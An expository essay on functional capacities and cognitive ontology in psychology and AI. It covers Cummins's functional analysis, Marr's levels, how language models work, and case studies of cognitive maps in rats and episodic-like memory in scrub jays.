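# Functional capacities in psychology and AI: cognitive ontology and the level of explanation between behaviour and mechanism

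## What a functional capacity is, and what a cognitive ontology lists

A functional capacity is something a system can do. Psychologists identify capacities such as memory, attention and planning by the part they play in producing behaviour, without specifying which cells or circuits implement them. A cognitive ontology is the set of capacities, states and processes that exist according to a theory of the mind, together with the relations between them. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have long disagreed over what belongs in that set and what evidence should change it. Researchers who study AI systems now face the same disagreement, because they must decide whether words like "memory" and "belief" apply to a machine.

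Suppose someone hears a phone number, waits ten seconds and repeats it. A record of behaviour contains the digits heard, the delay and the digits repeated. At the functional level, a psychologist adds that the person held the number in short-term memory. An account of the mechanism, meaning the organised parts and activities that produce the phenomenon, describes what the neurons did during the delay. Some may have kept firing after the sound stopped, or the connections between them may have changed briefly.

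The mechanism is the least settled of these three descriptions, and much of the evidence comes from monkeys remembering a place on a screen, not from people remembering digits. Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while monkeys remembered one of eight locations for about 1.5 seconds. The neurons alternated between "On" states, averaging 192 milliseconds, when their firing carried the location, and "Off" states, averaging 146 milliseconds, when they fell back to their resting rate. Even in the Off states, the location left a trace in which pairs of neurons tended to fire in close succession, a sign that connections had changed. Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working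 memory maintenance*, ran a similar task and found that firing pooled across the population stayed elevated throughout single trials, with no more silent periods than expected by chance. They also saw moments when the firing carried less information about the location, so the two results partly overlap, but they concluded that distributed firing is enough to hold the memory. Psychologists used the term "short-term memory" for decades without knowing which account is right.

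### Functional analysis

Saying that people can repeat a number because they have short-term memory does not explain much. In *Functional Analysis*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1975) described how psychologists explain more. They break a capacity into other capacities, such that exercising these in an organised way amounts to exercising the original one. "Organised" means in an order that could be written as a program or a flow chart. For example, an assembly line can produce a refrigerator because each station can do its own small task and the tasks happen in the right order. Cummins (1983) applied the account to perception and cognition at length in *The Nature of Psychological Explanation*.

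The best-known analysis of the phone-number task is the psychologist Alan Baddeley's "phonological loop". The person converts the digits into a code based on sound and places them in a store. As *From Grapheme to Phonological Output* describes the model, a trace in this store lasts about two seconds, and silent repetition refreshes it, so a ten-second wait takes four or five rounds of rehearsal. The person then says the sequence aloud.

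Cummins held that an analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original, when they differ from it in kind, and when the organisation that joins them is complex. By these criteria the loop is only a moderately good explanation, since a store that holds sounds for two seconds is still a memory, though a more limited one. The theory of computation does much better, because it can explain how logic problems are solved in terms of storing ones and zeros. That explanation depends almost entirely on the organisation and very little on the physical parts. Cummins thought this made it plausible that a person and a machine could solve a problem for substantially the same reason, whereas a bell and a synthesizer that make similar sounds have little else in common.

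The simpler capacities need not belong to separate parts of the system. Cummins's later essay *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* gives the example of multiplying 27 by 32, which breaks down into multiplying 2 by 7, adding 5 and 1, and so on. The whole person does each of these things, and nobody has found a component of the brain for adding 5 and 1. Likewise, one can establish that people rehearse without supposing that they have a rehearsal organ.

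The same essay distinguishes capacities from what Cummins called incidental effects. For example, two machines might both have the capacity to multiply, one working digit by digit, as taught in school, and the other by repeated addition. The second machine takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, but the first does not. That extra time is an incidental effect. Nobody would build a theory of multiplication to explain it, but we can use it to tell which method a machine uses.

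Psychologists have relied on effects of this sort to study the phonological loop. *The role of consciousness in the phonological loop* reviews the main ones. People who speak faster can remember more words, and words that take longer to say are harder to remember. Both effects make sense if people keep the words in mind by saying them silently. But they do not establish every part of the analysis. Baddeley and his colleague Graham Hitch first tried a single speech-based component with no separate store for sounds. *The maxispan procedure makes the phonological similarity effect disappear* returns to a version of that idea, in which the loop holds plans for pronouncing the items and their sounds depend on attention outside the loop. The evidence is that people normally confuse letters that sound alike, but stopped doing so when they rehearsed only some of the letters. So researchers can agree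 that people have the capacity and on what to call it, while disagreeing about what it consists of.

### Marr's levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, offered another way to sort explanations. Marr (1982) argued in *The Philosophy and the Approach* that recording from neurons had shown what cells do but not why they do it, and that fully understanding any information-processing system requires answering three kinds of question. His example was a supermarket cash register.

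The computational theory covers what the register computes and why. The register adds, which Marr derived from what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not matter, splitting them into two piles does not change the total, and returning an item cancels its price. Together these conditions pick out addition and rule out multiplication. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the register adds, for instance by using Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9. The level of hardware implementation covers what physically carries out the procedure. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register, but the child uses neurons and the register uses wires and transistors.

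The functional level does not exactly match any of Marr's three levels. Cummins pointed out that stating precisely what someone with a capacity can do, in terms of which inputs lead to which outputs, is what Marr called the computational problem. Breaking the capacity into a store and a rehearsal process begins to describe a procedure, which belongs to Marr's algorithmic level, but the algorithm is incomplete because it can leave open how the system encodes the digits. Marr's computational theory also includes an argument that the computation suits the task, which a functional analysis can omit. Readers of Marr also disagree about where the top level ends. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) note that some researchers use it for the functional capacities of human inference, while others use it for an idealised competence that actual performance only approximates.

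McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, traced the difficulty to the scheme itself. In moving down from computation to algorithm, Marr both divided the system into smaller pieces and switched from describing the pieces by their role in the whole to describing them by their own form. One can be done without the other. The same air valve is a choke when it sits above the fuel jets of a carburettor and a throttle when it sits below them, although its size has not changed. McClamrock proposed treating Marr's three levels as kinds of question to ask at every level of organisation, however many a system has. A computer may have several, from the accounting task through the programming language and the machine code to the logic gates.

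That proposal fits the phone-number case well. One can ask Marr's questions about remembering the number (what it achieves, by what steps, and in what tissue) and then ask them again about rehearsal. The functional level therefore includes any description in terms of capacities and how they interact, at any level of detail.

### Functionalism and multiple realisation

Functional analysis is a method of explanation that doesn't require any view about what minds are. Functionalism, in the sense that matters most to philosophers, is such a view. Block's *What Is Functionalism?* (2007) defines it as the thesis that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal role. For example, tissue damage tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause a wish to be rid of it and an effort to move the injured part away from harm. Behaviourists also tied mental states to stimuli and responses, but they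 denied that the states cause anything and left out the relations between mental states. If a state is defined by its causal role, quite different physical systems can have the same state, which philosophers call multiple realisation. Marr's *Vision* (1982) gives a small-scale example in which a piece of retina roughly computes a mathematical formula for filtering an image, and a silicon chip is built to do the same. Multiple realisation is the reason for thinking that a brain and a computer could share a capacity. Block's main worry about functionalism is that it seems something could fill the causal role of pain and feel nothing. This worry has much less force for a capacity like holding a number in mind, because the definition requires only that the system do the job.

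### Three meanings of "cognitive ontology"

Janssen, Klein and Slors (2017), in *What Is a Cognitive Ontology, Anyway?*, distinguish three uses of "cognitive ontology". The first, which is the one used here, is a proposal about which cognitive states and processes exist and how they are related. For example, one theory of reading includes two processes for decoding written words, one through the sounds of the letters and one through recognising the whole word, while a rival might include only one. The term can also mean a standard vocabulary, which databases need in order to treat one laboratory's "V5" and another's "MT" as the same brain area. Philosophers also use it for the most general types of thing that a theory of cognition may contain, such as states as opposed to processes, or innate modules as opposed to learned associations.

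The three uses affect one another. If two laboratories give the same name to different tasks, they may believe they are studying the same process, and their shared vocabulary can then hide a disagreement about what exists.

Much of the argument over such proposals is about whether a capacity is a natural kind, a category that supports prediction and explanation because it matches structure in the world. Gold is a standard example, since a chemist who has tested one sample can predict how the next will behave. The category "things that weigh a kilogram" supports few predictions about anything other than weight.

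### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and mixes in information from them accordingly. Another part of the layer then transforms the list at each position separately. The numbers each layer computes are called activations, and they vary with the input. The weights, which determine how each layer computes, stay fixed after training. The model uses the final activations to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

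Language models are usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The resulting model continues documents, which is different from answering questions helpfully. Developers then train it to act as an assistant, using example conversations and rewarding answers that get high scores from human raters, other models or automatic checks.

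Such a model can also repeat a phone number, even one that appeared many pages earlier. But the digits are still in its input, where attention heads can use them directly, so the model has no two-second trace to refresh and doesn't need rehearsal. The person and the model share a capacity on a coarse description, as Cummins's two multiplying machines do, but have little in common on a finer one. Whether the model has "short-term memory" depends partly on how much of the human analysis the term is taken to include.

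Looking inside the network does not automatically settle such questions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe that individual neurons and attention heads, the obvious parts of a network, often do not match recognisable functions. Many researchers now look instead for "features", which may be directions in activation space, spread over many neurons. One popular method of extracting features yields a few coarse ones or many fine ones, depending on the experimenter's settings. Williams and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct way to divide up a network, and that a division is good to the extent that it helps explain, predict or change what the network does. If they are right, researchers still have to decide what they want to explain before a search for mechanisms can give them a list of capacities.

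It is therefore an open question whether functional capacities are a good way to describe AI systems and, if they are, whether researchers should borrow them from psychology or define new ones. Psychologists have faced a similar choice each time they extended a human term to another animal. Four questions are useful for any proposed capacity, whether in a rat or a language model. What evidence supported it, and did the tests have construct validity, meaning that they measured the capacity they were said to measure? What rival explanation did critics offer, especially a deflationary one, which replaces the capacity with something like simple association or surface cues? Did anyone find a mechanism? Did researchers keep the term, split it or replace it?

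## Cognitive maps in rats

A cognitive map is knowledge of how places are laid out, as opposed to a memory of the turns that lead from one to the next. The American psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats have such maps, based entirely on how they ran through mazes. In 1971, researchers first reported cells in a rat's brain that looked like parts of a map. In the meantime, psychologists had to decide what such a proposal meant and whether it explained anything.

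Tolman's opponents were stimulus-response theorists, who explained learning as the strengthening of connections between what an animal senses and what it does. On their theory, if a hungry rat turns left at a junction and soon finds food, it becomes more likely to turn left there again. A rat that knows a maze has acquired a chain of such habits. Delmore (2025) recounts in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that Clark Hull, the leading theorist of this school, compared the brain to an automatic switchboard that routes signals from the senses to the muscles. The theory predicts that rats learn a maze only if running it brings a reward, and that they learn movements rather than places.

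### Latent learning

Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) tested the claim about reward. They ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions, each with one dead-end arm, and counted entries into dead ends as errors. Each rat ran once a day, and the curves in Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* cover 22 days. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. Another never found food and kept making many errors, although Ormrod (2008) points out that these rats also improved somewhat. The third group found no food for the first ten days, then found it from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* describes a sharp drop in this group's errors on day 12. By then the rats were doing as well as those that had found food every day, and Ormrod notes that they later did better.

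A rat could discover the food only at the end of its run on day 11, so it had received a single reward before its run on day 12. If rewards had to strengthen the correct turn at each of 14 junctions, errors should have fallen gradually, as they had in the group fed from the start. The rats must have learned much about the maze during the ten days without food, but had no reason to use what they had learned. Tolman called this latent learning, and psychologists have since distinguished what an animal has learned from how it performs.

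The experiment is much weaker evidence of what the rats had learned. A rat that knew only which turn led onwards at each junction, and nothing of the maze's overall layout, would also have improved as soon as it had a reason to hurry. A stimulus-response theorist could also argue that something other than food, such as being taken out of the maze at the end, had been rewarding the rats all along. The small improvement in the unfed rats is consistent with this. Tolman needed a different experiment to show that rats learn places, though textbooks often present this result as evidence of a map.

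### The sunburst maze

Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish (1946) trained rats to cross a circular table, enter an alley on the far side and follow several turns to a box of food. After 12 runs, the experimenters blocked the alley and added 18 straight paths that radiated from the table. The rats tried the old alley, found it blocked, returned to the table and went a few inches down many of the new paths. Each rat finally chose one path and ran to the end of it.

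Tolman (1948) reported that 36 percent of the rats chose path 6, which ended about four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Random choice among the 18 paths would have given about 6 percent. If the rats had learned a habit of running into the alley, they should have favoured the paths nearest to it. The only other popular choice was path 1, which led towards the side of the room where the rats had been fed. Tolman concluded that they had learned where the food was.

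A simpler explanation is that the rats headed for a lamp near the food box, which shone along the last stretch of the training route and was left on during the test. Delmore points out this possibility, and notes that several well-known accounts of the experiment do not mention the lamp. Later results with similar mazes were less favourable. Roddy Grieves and Paul Dudchenko (2013) found that their rats failed to take a new shortcut, though they did take one they had used before. According to *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, psychology textbooks leave out the follow-up studies, so readers tend to take the 1946 result as final. The same history notes that Tolman and his colleagues did not use the term "cognitive map" in the 1946 paper. They wrote of an "expectancy theory", in which the rat comes to expect food at a certain place.

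Tolman introduced the cognitive map in his 1948 essay *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*. He compared the brain to a control room rather than to Hull's switchboard. In his account, the brain turns incoming signals into a tentative map of routes, paths and relationships in the environment, and this map determines the animal's response. A narrow "strip map" contains one path to the goal and is of little use if that path is blocked, whereas a broad, comprehensive map lets the animal find another way. Tolman ended by applying the idea to people, suggesting that narrow maps were partly to blame for prejudice and war.

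### A summary of behaviour or a claim about the brain

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), writing in the same volume of the journal that carried Tolman's essay, drew a distinction that psychologists still use. They divided the unobserved things in psychological theories into intervening variables, which only summarise data, and hypothetical constructs, which are supposed to exist. In their examples from physics, a wire's electrical resistance is an intervening variable because it only summarises how much current will flow at a given voltage, while electrons are hypothetical constructs because saying that they exist goes beyond what any set of measurements contains.

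Hull's theory gave them a worked case. Hull calculated "habit strength" from four things an experimenter can measure, which were the amount of reward (w), its delay (t), the gap in time between stimulus and response (t′) and the number of rewarded trials (N):

habit strength = M(1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

The other letters are constants. MacCorquodale and Meehl observed that one could name the last bracket, calling it "cumulative reinforcement" for example, or multiply the brackets together in other ways and name the results. They counted 15 sets of variables that would fit the data equally well. Asking whether cumulative reinforcement exists is only asking whether the equation is correct, and the choice among the 15 sets is a matter of convenience. But if Hull had added that habit strength was a change in the nervous system, that claim could be false even if the equation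 fitted perfectly.

The distinction gives two readings of the map. As an intervening variable, "this rat has a map of the maze" is shorthand for a set of predictions, such as that the rat will take another path to the food if someone blocks the usual one, and that it will head the right way from a new starting point. No neuroscientific finding could refute this, because it is not a claim about what is inside the rat. As a hypothetical construct, the map is something in the rat that stores the layout and guides its choices. A rat could then do everything Tolman reported without having a map, for example if it were running towards a lamp.

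Tolman's own position is unclear. In the 1948 essay he wrote that "something like a field map of the environment gets established in the rat's brain", but by 1959 he was calling such concepts "merely an aid to thinking". MacCorquodale and Meehl thought that Tolman's theories were almost free of hypothetical constructs, and in 1954 they dismissed the maps as metaphors that covered gaps in the theory. Delmore goes further and argues that Tolman meant the map as a diagram or figure of speech for the causes of behaviour that a psychologist can describe without physiology, not as something in the rat's head. Tolman hardly mentioned maps again in the remaining 12 years of his career, which supports this interpretation, but his sentence about the rat's brain is hard to reconcile with it.

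Whatever Tolman intended, only the stronger reading gave neuroscientists something to look for. MacCorquodale and Meehl had warned that theorists can slip from one reading to the other without saying so. They complained that Freud's followers introduced "libido" as a general name for sexual needs, then wrote as if it were a fluid that could be dammed up, although the nervous system has no pipes to carry such a fluid. They thought it fair to require that a hypothetical construct be compatible with what is known about the brain. The term "cognitive map" similarly went from summarising behaviour to naming an entity, but there turned out to be better grounds for placing that entity in the nervous system.

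### Place cells, lesions and grid cells

John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky (1971) recorded from the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe, while rats moved about on a platform. Of 76 cells, eight fired only or mostly when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and facing a particular way. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky suggested that the hippocampus provides the rest of the brain with a spatial map. Eight cells were weak evidence, but researchers later found many more of these "place cells". In open enclosures, most place cells fire in a particular location whichever way the rat is facing, and the locations for different cells collectively cover the floor.

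O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel (1978) built a theory on these findings in *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. They wrote that Tolman had never specified the properties of maps in detail, and they specified these properties by contrasting maps with routes. An animal following a route heads for one landmark after another in a fixed order, and removing some of the landmarks can leave it lost. A map holds much more information, still works if a few landmarks are missing, and allows the animal to reach a goal by different paths. A map should also be slower to use because it requires more calculation.

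Richard Morris, Paul Garrud, Nicholas Rawlins and O'Keefe (1982) tested whether rats need the hippocampus to find their way, which place cells alone could not show. They used a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface. Nothing at the platform marked its position, so the rats had to work it out from the surrounding room. Normal rats, and rats with damage only to the cortex above the hippocampus, soon swam almost straight to it. Rats without a hippocampus took much longer. They could swim to the platform when it was made visible, so they could still see and swim, and still wanted to get out of the water. When the researchers removed the platform, the normal rats searched where it had been, while the rats without a hippocampus showed no preference for that area.

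Howard Eichenbaum, Caroline Stewart and Morris (1990) refined the result by cutting a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus to other regions. Their rats could learn to reach a hidden platform if they always started from the same point, but did badly from new starting points. This is roughly what we would expect of an animal that can learn a route but has trouble with a map.

Torkel Hafting, Marianne Fyhn and colleagues (2005) then described grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires in many places, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. The pattern persisted when the researchers turned out the lights, which suggests that the cells keep track of position partly from the rat's own movements. The regular lattice could also give the brain a measure of distance, which a collection of place cells doesn't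 obviously provide.

These findings confirmed that a rat's brain keeps track of where the animal is, separately from any particular turn or reward, which was the part of Tolman's proposal that stimulus-response theorists had most resisted. Damage to this system impairs flexible navigation in particular. The findings also changed the proposal by showing that the hippocampus does not contain anything like a small picture of the world. Neighbouring place cells need not represent neighbouring places, and a cell can fire in unrelated places in two different rooms.

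Researchers also came to see the map as one of several systems that guide a rat's behaviour. Mark Packard and James McGaugh (1996) trained rats to reach food in one arm of a cross-shaped maze and then started them from the opposite side. A rat that had learned a place would go to the same arm as before, while one that had learned a turn would go to the opposite arm. On day 8 most rats went to the place, but by day 16 most repeated the turn. Injecting an anaesthetic into the hippocampus on day 8 removed the preference for the place. Injecting it into the caudate nucleus, a region involved in habits, on day 16 made the rats go to the place again. The same rat could therefore learn both a place, as Tolman had described, and a turn, as Hull had.

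### Simpler explanations of shortcuts

Most biologists and psychologists continued to treat new shortcuts as the test of whether an animal has a map. In *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps?*, Bennett (1996) argued that no animal had passed this test, because none of the claims he surveyed about insects, birds, rodents, primates and humans ruled out all three other explanations for an apparent shortcut. The animal may have taken the route before, when nobody was watching. It may be using path integration, which means keeping a running total of the distances and directions it has travelled so that it can go straight back to its starting point without remembering landmarks. Or it may recognise a familiar landmark from a new angle, walk towards it and then continue as usual.

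One of these claims came from Emil Menzel (1973), who carried chimpanzees around an enclosure while an experimenter hid food in it. The chimpanzees later collected the food by efficient routes, without retracing the experimenter's path. Bennett replied that they might have gone to landmarks they knew and, on arriving, noticed other landmarks near the food. Rats in the sunburst maze might likewise have used the lamp as a landmark.

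Bennett also complained that researchers meant incompatible things by "cognitive map". Tolman, O'Keefe and Nadel meant a powerful memory that makes new shortcuts possible. The psychologist Charles Gallistel meant any record in the nervous system of the geometry of the surroundings that an animal uses to plan its movements. By that definition, every animal has a map, even one that only follows routes. Bennett recommended giving up the term.

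Some researchers responded by questioning the test. *Functional Considerations in Animal Navigation* argues that working out a shortcut takes fairly little computation, and that navigation systems form a spectrum rather than dividing into simple associations and complex maps. If so, a shortcut is weak evidence that an animal has a map, and a simpler explanation of the shortcut is equally weak evidence that it lacks one. Grid cells also complicate Bennett's argument. Bennett treated path integration as an alternative to a map, but the brain's mapping system seems to use path integration as a source of information. The distinction still matters for an animal that can only return to its starting point, since a map relates many places to one another.

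Others improved the experiments. Lee Harten and colleagues (2020) tracked young fruit bats from their first flight outdoors, so they knew where each bat had been. The bats took shortcuts that were certainly new, both within their home ranges and from outside them. Miller (2021), in *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps*, considers new shortcuts an important criterion of a cognitive map. The tracking rules out Bennett's first alternative, but familiar landmarks are harder to exclude because a bat in flight can see a long way.

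Recordings from the hippocampus provide a different kind of evidence. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster (2013) found that, shortly before a rat set off for a remembered goal, its place cells fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path from its current location to the goal, even when the rat had not travelled from that starting point to that goal before. John Widloski and Foster (2022) moved barriers around an arena and found that the sequences then traced paths around them. A rat would not need these sequences merely to walk towards a familiar landmark, but their existence does not prove that it uses them to choose its path.

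An animal can have a map without relying on it. Wang and Spelke (2002) reviewed evidence that much of the behaviour once credited to maps depends on representations that are centred on the animal, change as it moves and cover only part of its surroundings. *Experiments challenge cognitive-map hypothesis in mice* (Yirka, 2021) describes work at the Wellcome Centre for Neural Circuits and Behaviour in the UK, where researchers startled mice into running to a shelter on the far side of an obstacle. The mice soon learned to run straight to the obstacle's edge, and they kept doing so after the researchers removed the obstacle. They had apparently memorised a useful spot on the way, whereas an animal using an up-to-date map would have gone directly to the shelter.

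Neuroscientists have mostly kept the term despite Bennett's advice. They usually apply it to the hippocampal system, which is narrower than what Tolman had in mind, though some now also use it for non-spatial knowledge. Bennett's complaint about definitions is therefore still justified, even though the evidence for a spatial map in the rat's brain is much better than in 1996.

### Whether the map explained anything before 1971

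Philosophers disagree about whether psychologists can explain a capacity without describing its mechanism, and the decades before place cells were discovered are a good test. In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, Piccinini and Craver (2011) argue that a functional analysis, which breaks a capacity into simpler ones, is a mechanism sketch that leaves out some of the structure and becomes a full mechanistic explanation when that structure is added. In an earlier post, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini had concluded from this view that psychology and neuroscience describe aspects of the same mechanisms and that psychological explanation is not autonomous.

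Part of the motivation is that people can easily mistake a description for an explanation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas but does not explain why heated gases expand. MacCorquodale and Meehl had used almost the same example, pointing out that one can derive the gas law from the theory that gases consist of moving particles, but not the reverse. Craver thinks a diagram of psychological processes has a similar limitation if its boxes do not correspond to real components. On his view, such a diagram either redescribes the behaviour or shows one way a system might produce it.

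Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, replies that psychologists can find out whether an analysis is true without matching the abilities it lists to physical parts. For example, if someone explains a child's ability to do long division as a combination of copying numbers, multiplying and so on, psychologists can test whether the child has each of these abilities and uses them when dividing. An analysis that passes these tests is more than a guess, and it can be more or less detailed, just as a description of a mechanism can. Barrett (2014), in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, likewise argues that psychological explanations can have explanatory force even when nothing is known about the neurology.

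Mark Povich, who defends mechanistic explanation against Weiskopf, agrees with him that an explanation should enable us to say what would have happened under other conditions, and to manipulate the phenomenon. By that standard, Tolman's map did explain something. It gave answers that Hull's theory did not about what rats would do if food appeared only after ten days, or if someone blocked the usual alley. On Tolman's account, a rat took path 6 rather than a path beside the old alley because it knew where the food was.

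Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, defends much of Piccinini and Craver's argument but allows that questions of this "why this and not that" form may not require any mention of parts. The example is Saul Sternberg's 1969 experiment, in which people memorised a list of digits and then judged whether a test digit was on it. They took as long to say "yes" as to say "no". Sternberg inferred that they compared the test digit with the whole list before answering, since stopping at a match would have made "yes" faster. This explains why "yes" was not faster, whatever brain mechanism made the comparisons. Tolman's answer about path 6 has the same form. If the rats were following the lamp, his answer was wrong, and another behavioural experiment could have shown why.

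Still, the map was a poor explanation even as psychology. Tolman's contemporary Edwin Guthrie complained in 1935 that Tolman's theory left the rat "buried in thought", because it described what the rat knew but not what it would do. Tolman did not supply an analysis of the kind Cummins described, which would have to include at least the capacities to work out one's present position, recall where the goal is and calculate the direction to it. O'Keefe and Nadel's contrast between maps and routes was a step towards such an analysis, and a psychologist with no interest in the hippocampus could have used that contrast to design experiments. Much of what was missing before 1971 was therefore psychological. Piccinini and Craver can reply that a sketch may omit functional details as well as structural ones, but then filling in a sketch does not always require neuroscience.

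Their position is stronger on how anyone could tell that the map was real. Half a century of behavioural experiments had left several explanations open, and some facts about the map would have been very hard to discover from behaviour alone. By day 16, the rats in Packard and McGaugh's maze were repeating a habitual turn, as Hull would have predicted, and an observer would have had little reason to think that they still knew where the food was. Packard and McGaugh had to inject the caudate nucleus to show that they did.

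## Episodic-like memory in scrub jays

Episodic memory is memory for particular events in one's own past, such as yesterday's lunch. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished it from semantic memory, which is general knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is in France. He first defined episodic memory by the information it holds, namely "temporally dated episodes or events" and their relations in time and space. But people can know what happened, where and when without remembering it, so he later added autonoetic ("self-knowing") consciousness to the definition. This is the feeling of going back in time and reliving the event.

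Brain damage can remove one kind of memory and largely spare the other. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) describes Clive Wearing, a musician who effectively lost his hippocampus to a viral infection. Wearing can still hold a conversation, play the organ and conduct a choir, but he forgets events within seconds.

Tulving's later definition makes episodic memory very hard to study in animals. Researchers can ask people whether they are reliving an event, but there is no agreed sign of reliving in animals that cannot talk. Recordings from the hippocampus helped to show that rats have a spatial map, but no recording would convince everyone that a rat was reliving an event. Tulving and many other psychologists held that only humans have episodic memory. Clayton and Dickinson (1998), in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, returned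 to the earlier definition and asked whether a bird remembers what happened, where and when.

### Worms and peanuts

Scrub jays are North American members of the crow family that hide food in many places and collect it later. Some of this food, such as insect larvae, soon rots, while nuts keep. A jay would waste less effort if it remembered how long ago it had hidden each item. Clayton and Dickinson gave hand-raised jays peanuts and their favourite food, wax worms, which are moth larvae.

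Each bird received an ice-cube tray filled with sand and surrounded by an unfamiliar arrangement of Lego bricks. A clear cover blocked one half of the tray, and the bird had 15 minutes to hide one of the foods in the other. After 120 hours, the experimenters opened the blocked half and offered the second food. Four hours later, the bird could search both halves. The worms were 4 hours old and still fresh if the bird had hidden them second, and 124 hours old if it had hidden them first.

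During training, three groups of birds learned different things about old worms. The Degrade group found that worms had decayed after 124 hours. The Replenish group always found fresh worms, because the experimenters replaced the old ones. The Pilfer group found that old worms had disappeared, as if another bird had stolen them. In the tests, the experimenters removed all the food and put in fresh sand, so the birds could not see or smell where the food had been. They recorded where each bird probed with its bill.

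| Group | Searched the worm side first after 4 hours | Searched the worm side first after 124 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Degrade | 80% | 0% |
| Replenish | 100% | 100% |
| Pilfer | 100% | 71% |

The total number of searches followed a similar pattern. After 124 hours, the Degrade group searched mostly on the peanut side and the Replenish group mostly on the worm side, while the Pilfer group had no significant preference. The groups were small, and the Degrade group had only five birds after excluding those that had not hidden both foods, so 80 percent means four birds. But the difference between the Degrade and Replenish groups was large, and it depended only on what the birds had learned about worms.

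Clayton and Dickinson concluded that the jays remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. They called this memory "episodic-like" because reliving an event has no obvious effect on the behaviour of an animal without language.

### Content, structure and flexibility

Most of the argument since then has been about "when". A rat can learn to press the left lever for water and the right lever for food, so ordinary association is enough to connect a what with a where. *Episodic memory in animals?* uses this example to explain why time appears to be the key element. Time also distinguishes two events that involve the same food in the same place.

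In *Can animals recall the past and plan for the future?*, Clayton, Bussey and Dickinson (2003) expanded the what-where-when criterion into three requirements. The first, content, is that the animal recalls, from one specific experience, what happened, where and when.

The second is structure, meaning that the three pieces of information must belong to a single memory, so that any one of them brings back the others. Suppose a jay hides worms on the left on Monday and more worms on the right on Friday. If it linked each place only to a food, and each food to the days it was hidden, both places would lead to "worms" and then to both days, so the jay could not tell which worms were old. Clayton, Yu and Dickinson found in 2001 that jays can tell such caches apart.

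The third requirement is flexibility, meaning the animal can combine the memory with something it learns later. In another experiment, jays hid worms and nuts in one tray, then learned from a different tray that worms rot sooner than they had expected. When they got the first tray back, they switched to searching for the nuts, although they still looked for worms they had hidden recently. The jays could not have decided to do this when they hid the food, because they did not yet know how soon the worms would rot.

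Together, the three requirements define a functional capacity. They cover what the memory contains, how its contents are connected and how the animal can use them, but include nothing about brain tissue or experience.

### Morgan's canon and the simpler explanations

Psychologists who study animals often follow Morgan's canon, named after the early comparative psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, the canon is that when an animal's behaviour has several plausible explanations, psychologists should favour the one that appeals to "lower" rather than "higher" mental faculties. By this rule, we should credit jays with episodic-like memory only if habits, associations or simpler kinds of memory cannot explain what they do.

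The main objection is that there is no general reason to expect the lower explanation to be true. It is often unclear which faculty is lower, and an explanation can be simple in one respect and complicated in another. For example, an account that uses only learned rules may need a new rule for every experiment. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that simplicity makes a hypothesis more plausible only in combination with background assumptions about the case. Some philosophers think Morgan would have agreed, because they read him as arguing that higher faculties evolved from lower ones and should therefore be rarer. That would be a reason to doubt at first that an unstudied species has a higher faculty, but it would count for much less once there were experiments. For the jays, it is more useful to ask which simpler explanations predict what they did.

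The Replenish group did not turn to the peanuts after 124 hours, which counts against the possibility that jays forget worms faster than peanuts. Selvino de Kort and colleagues later used foods that ripen, so that old caches were better than new ones, and found that jays learned this just as accurately.

Another possibility is that the jays judged how familiar the tray looked, and searched for worms if it seemed recently seen. This would have worked early in training, when the birds hid both foods on the same day and waited either 4 or 124 hours. It would have failed in the tests, because every bird had last seen the tray 4 hours earlier, whether the worms were fresh or old.

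A jay might also remember that it had hidden worms but lose track of where. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025) tested this in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* by adding two trays in which the birds had hidden nothing. A jay that had lost track should search all four trays, while one that remembered should go to the nuts. Only four birds completed both tests. After 4 hours, all four went first to the worms. After 76 hours, one went first to the nuts, one to the worms and two to the empty trays. Over the full 20 minutes, the nut tray received the most searches on average, but the change in preference between the two delays was not statistically significant. Worsfold and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as supporting the earlier findings. The support is weak, because the first searches after the long delay look more like forgetting than those in 1998, when all five birds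 in the Degrade group went straight to the peanut side.

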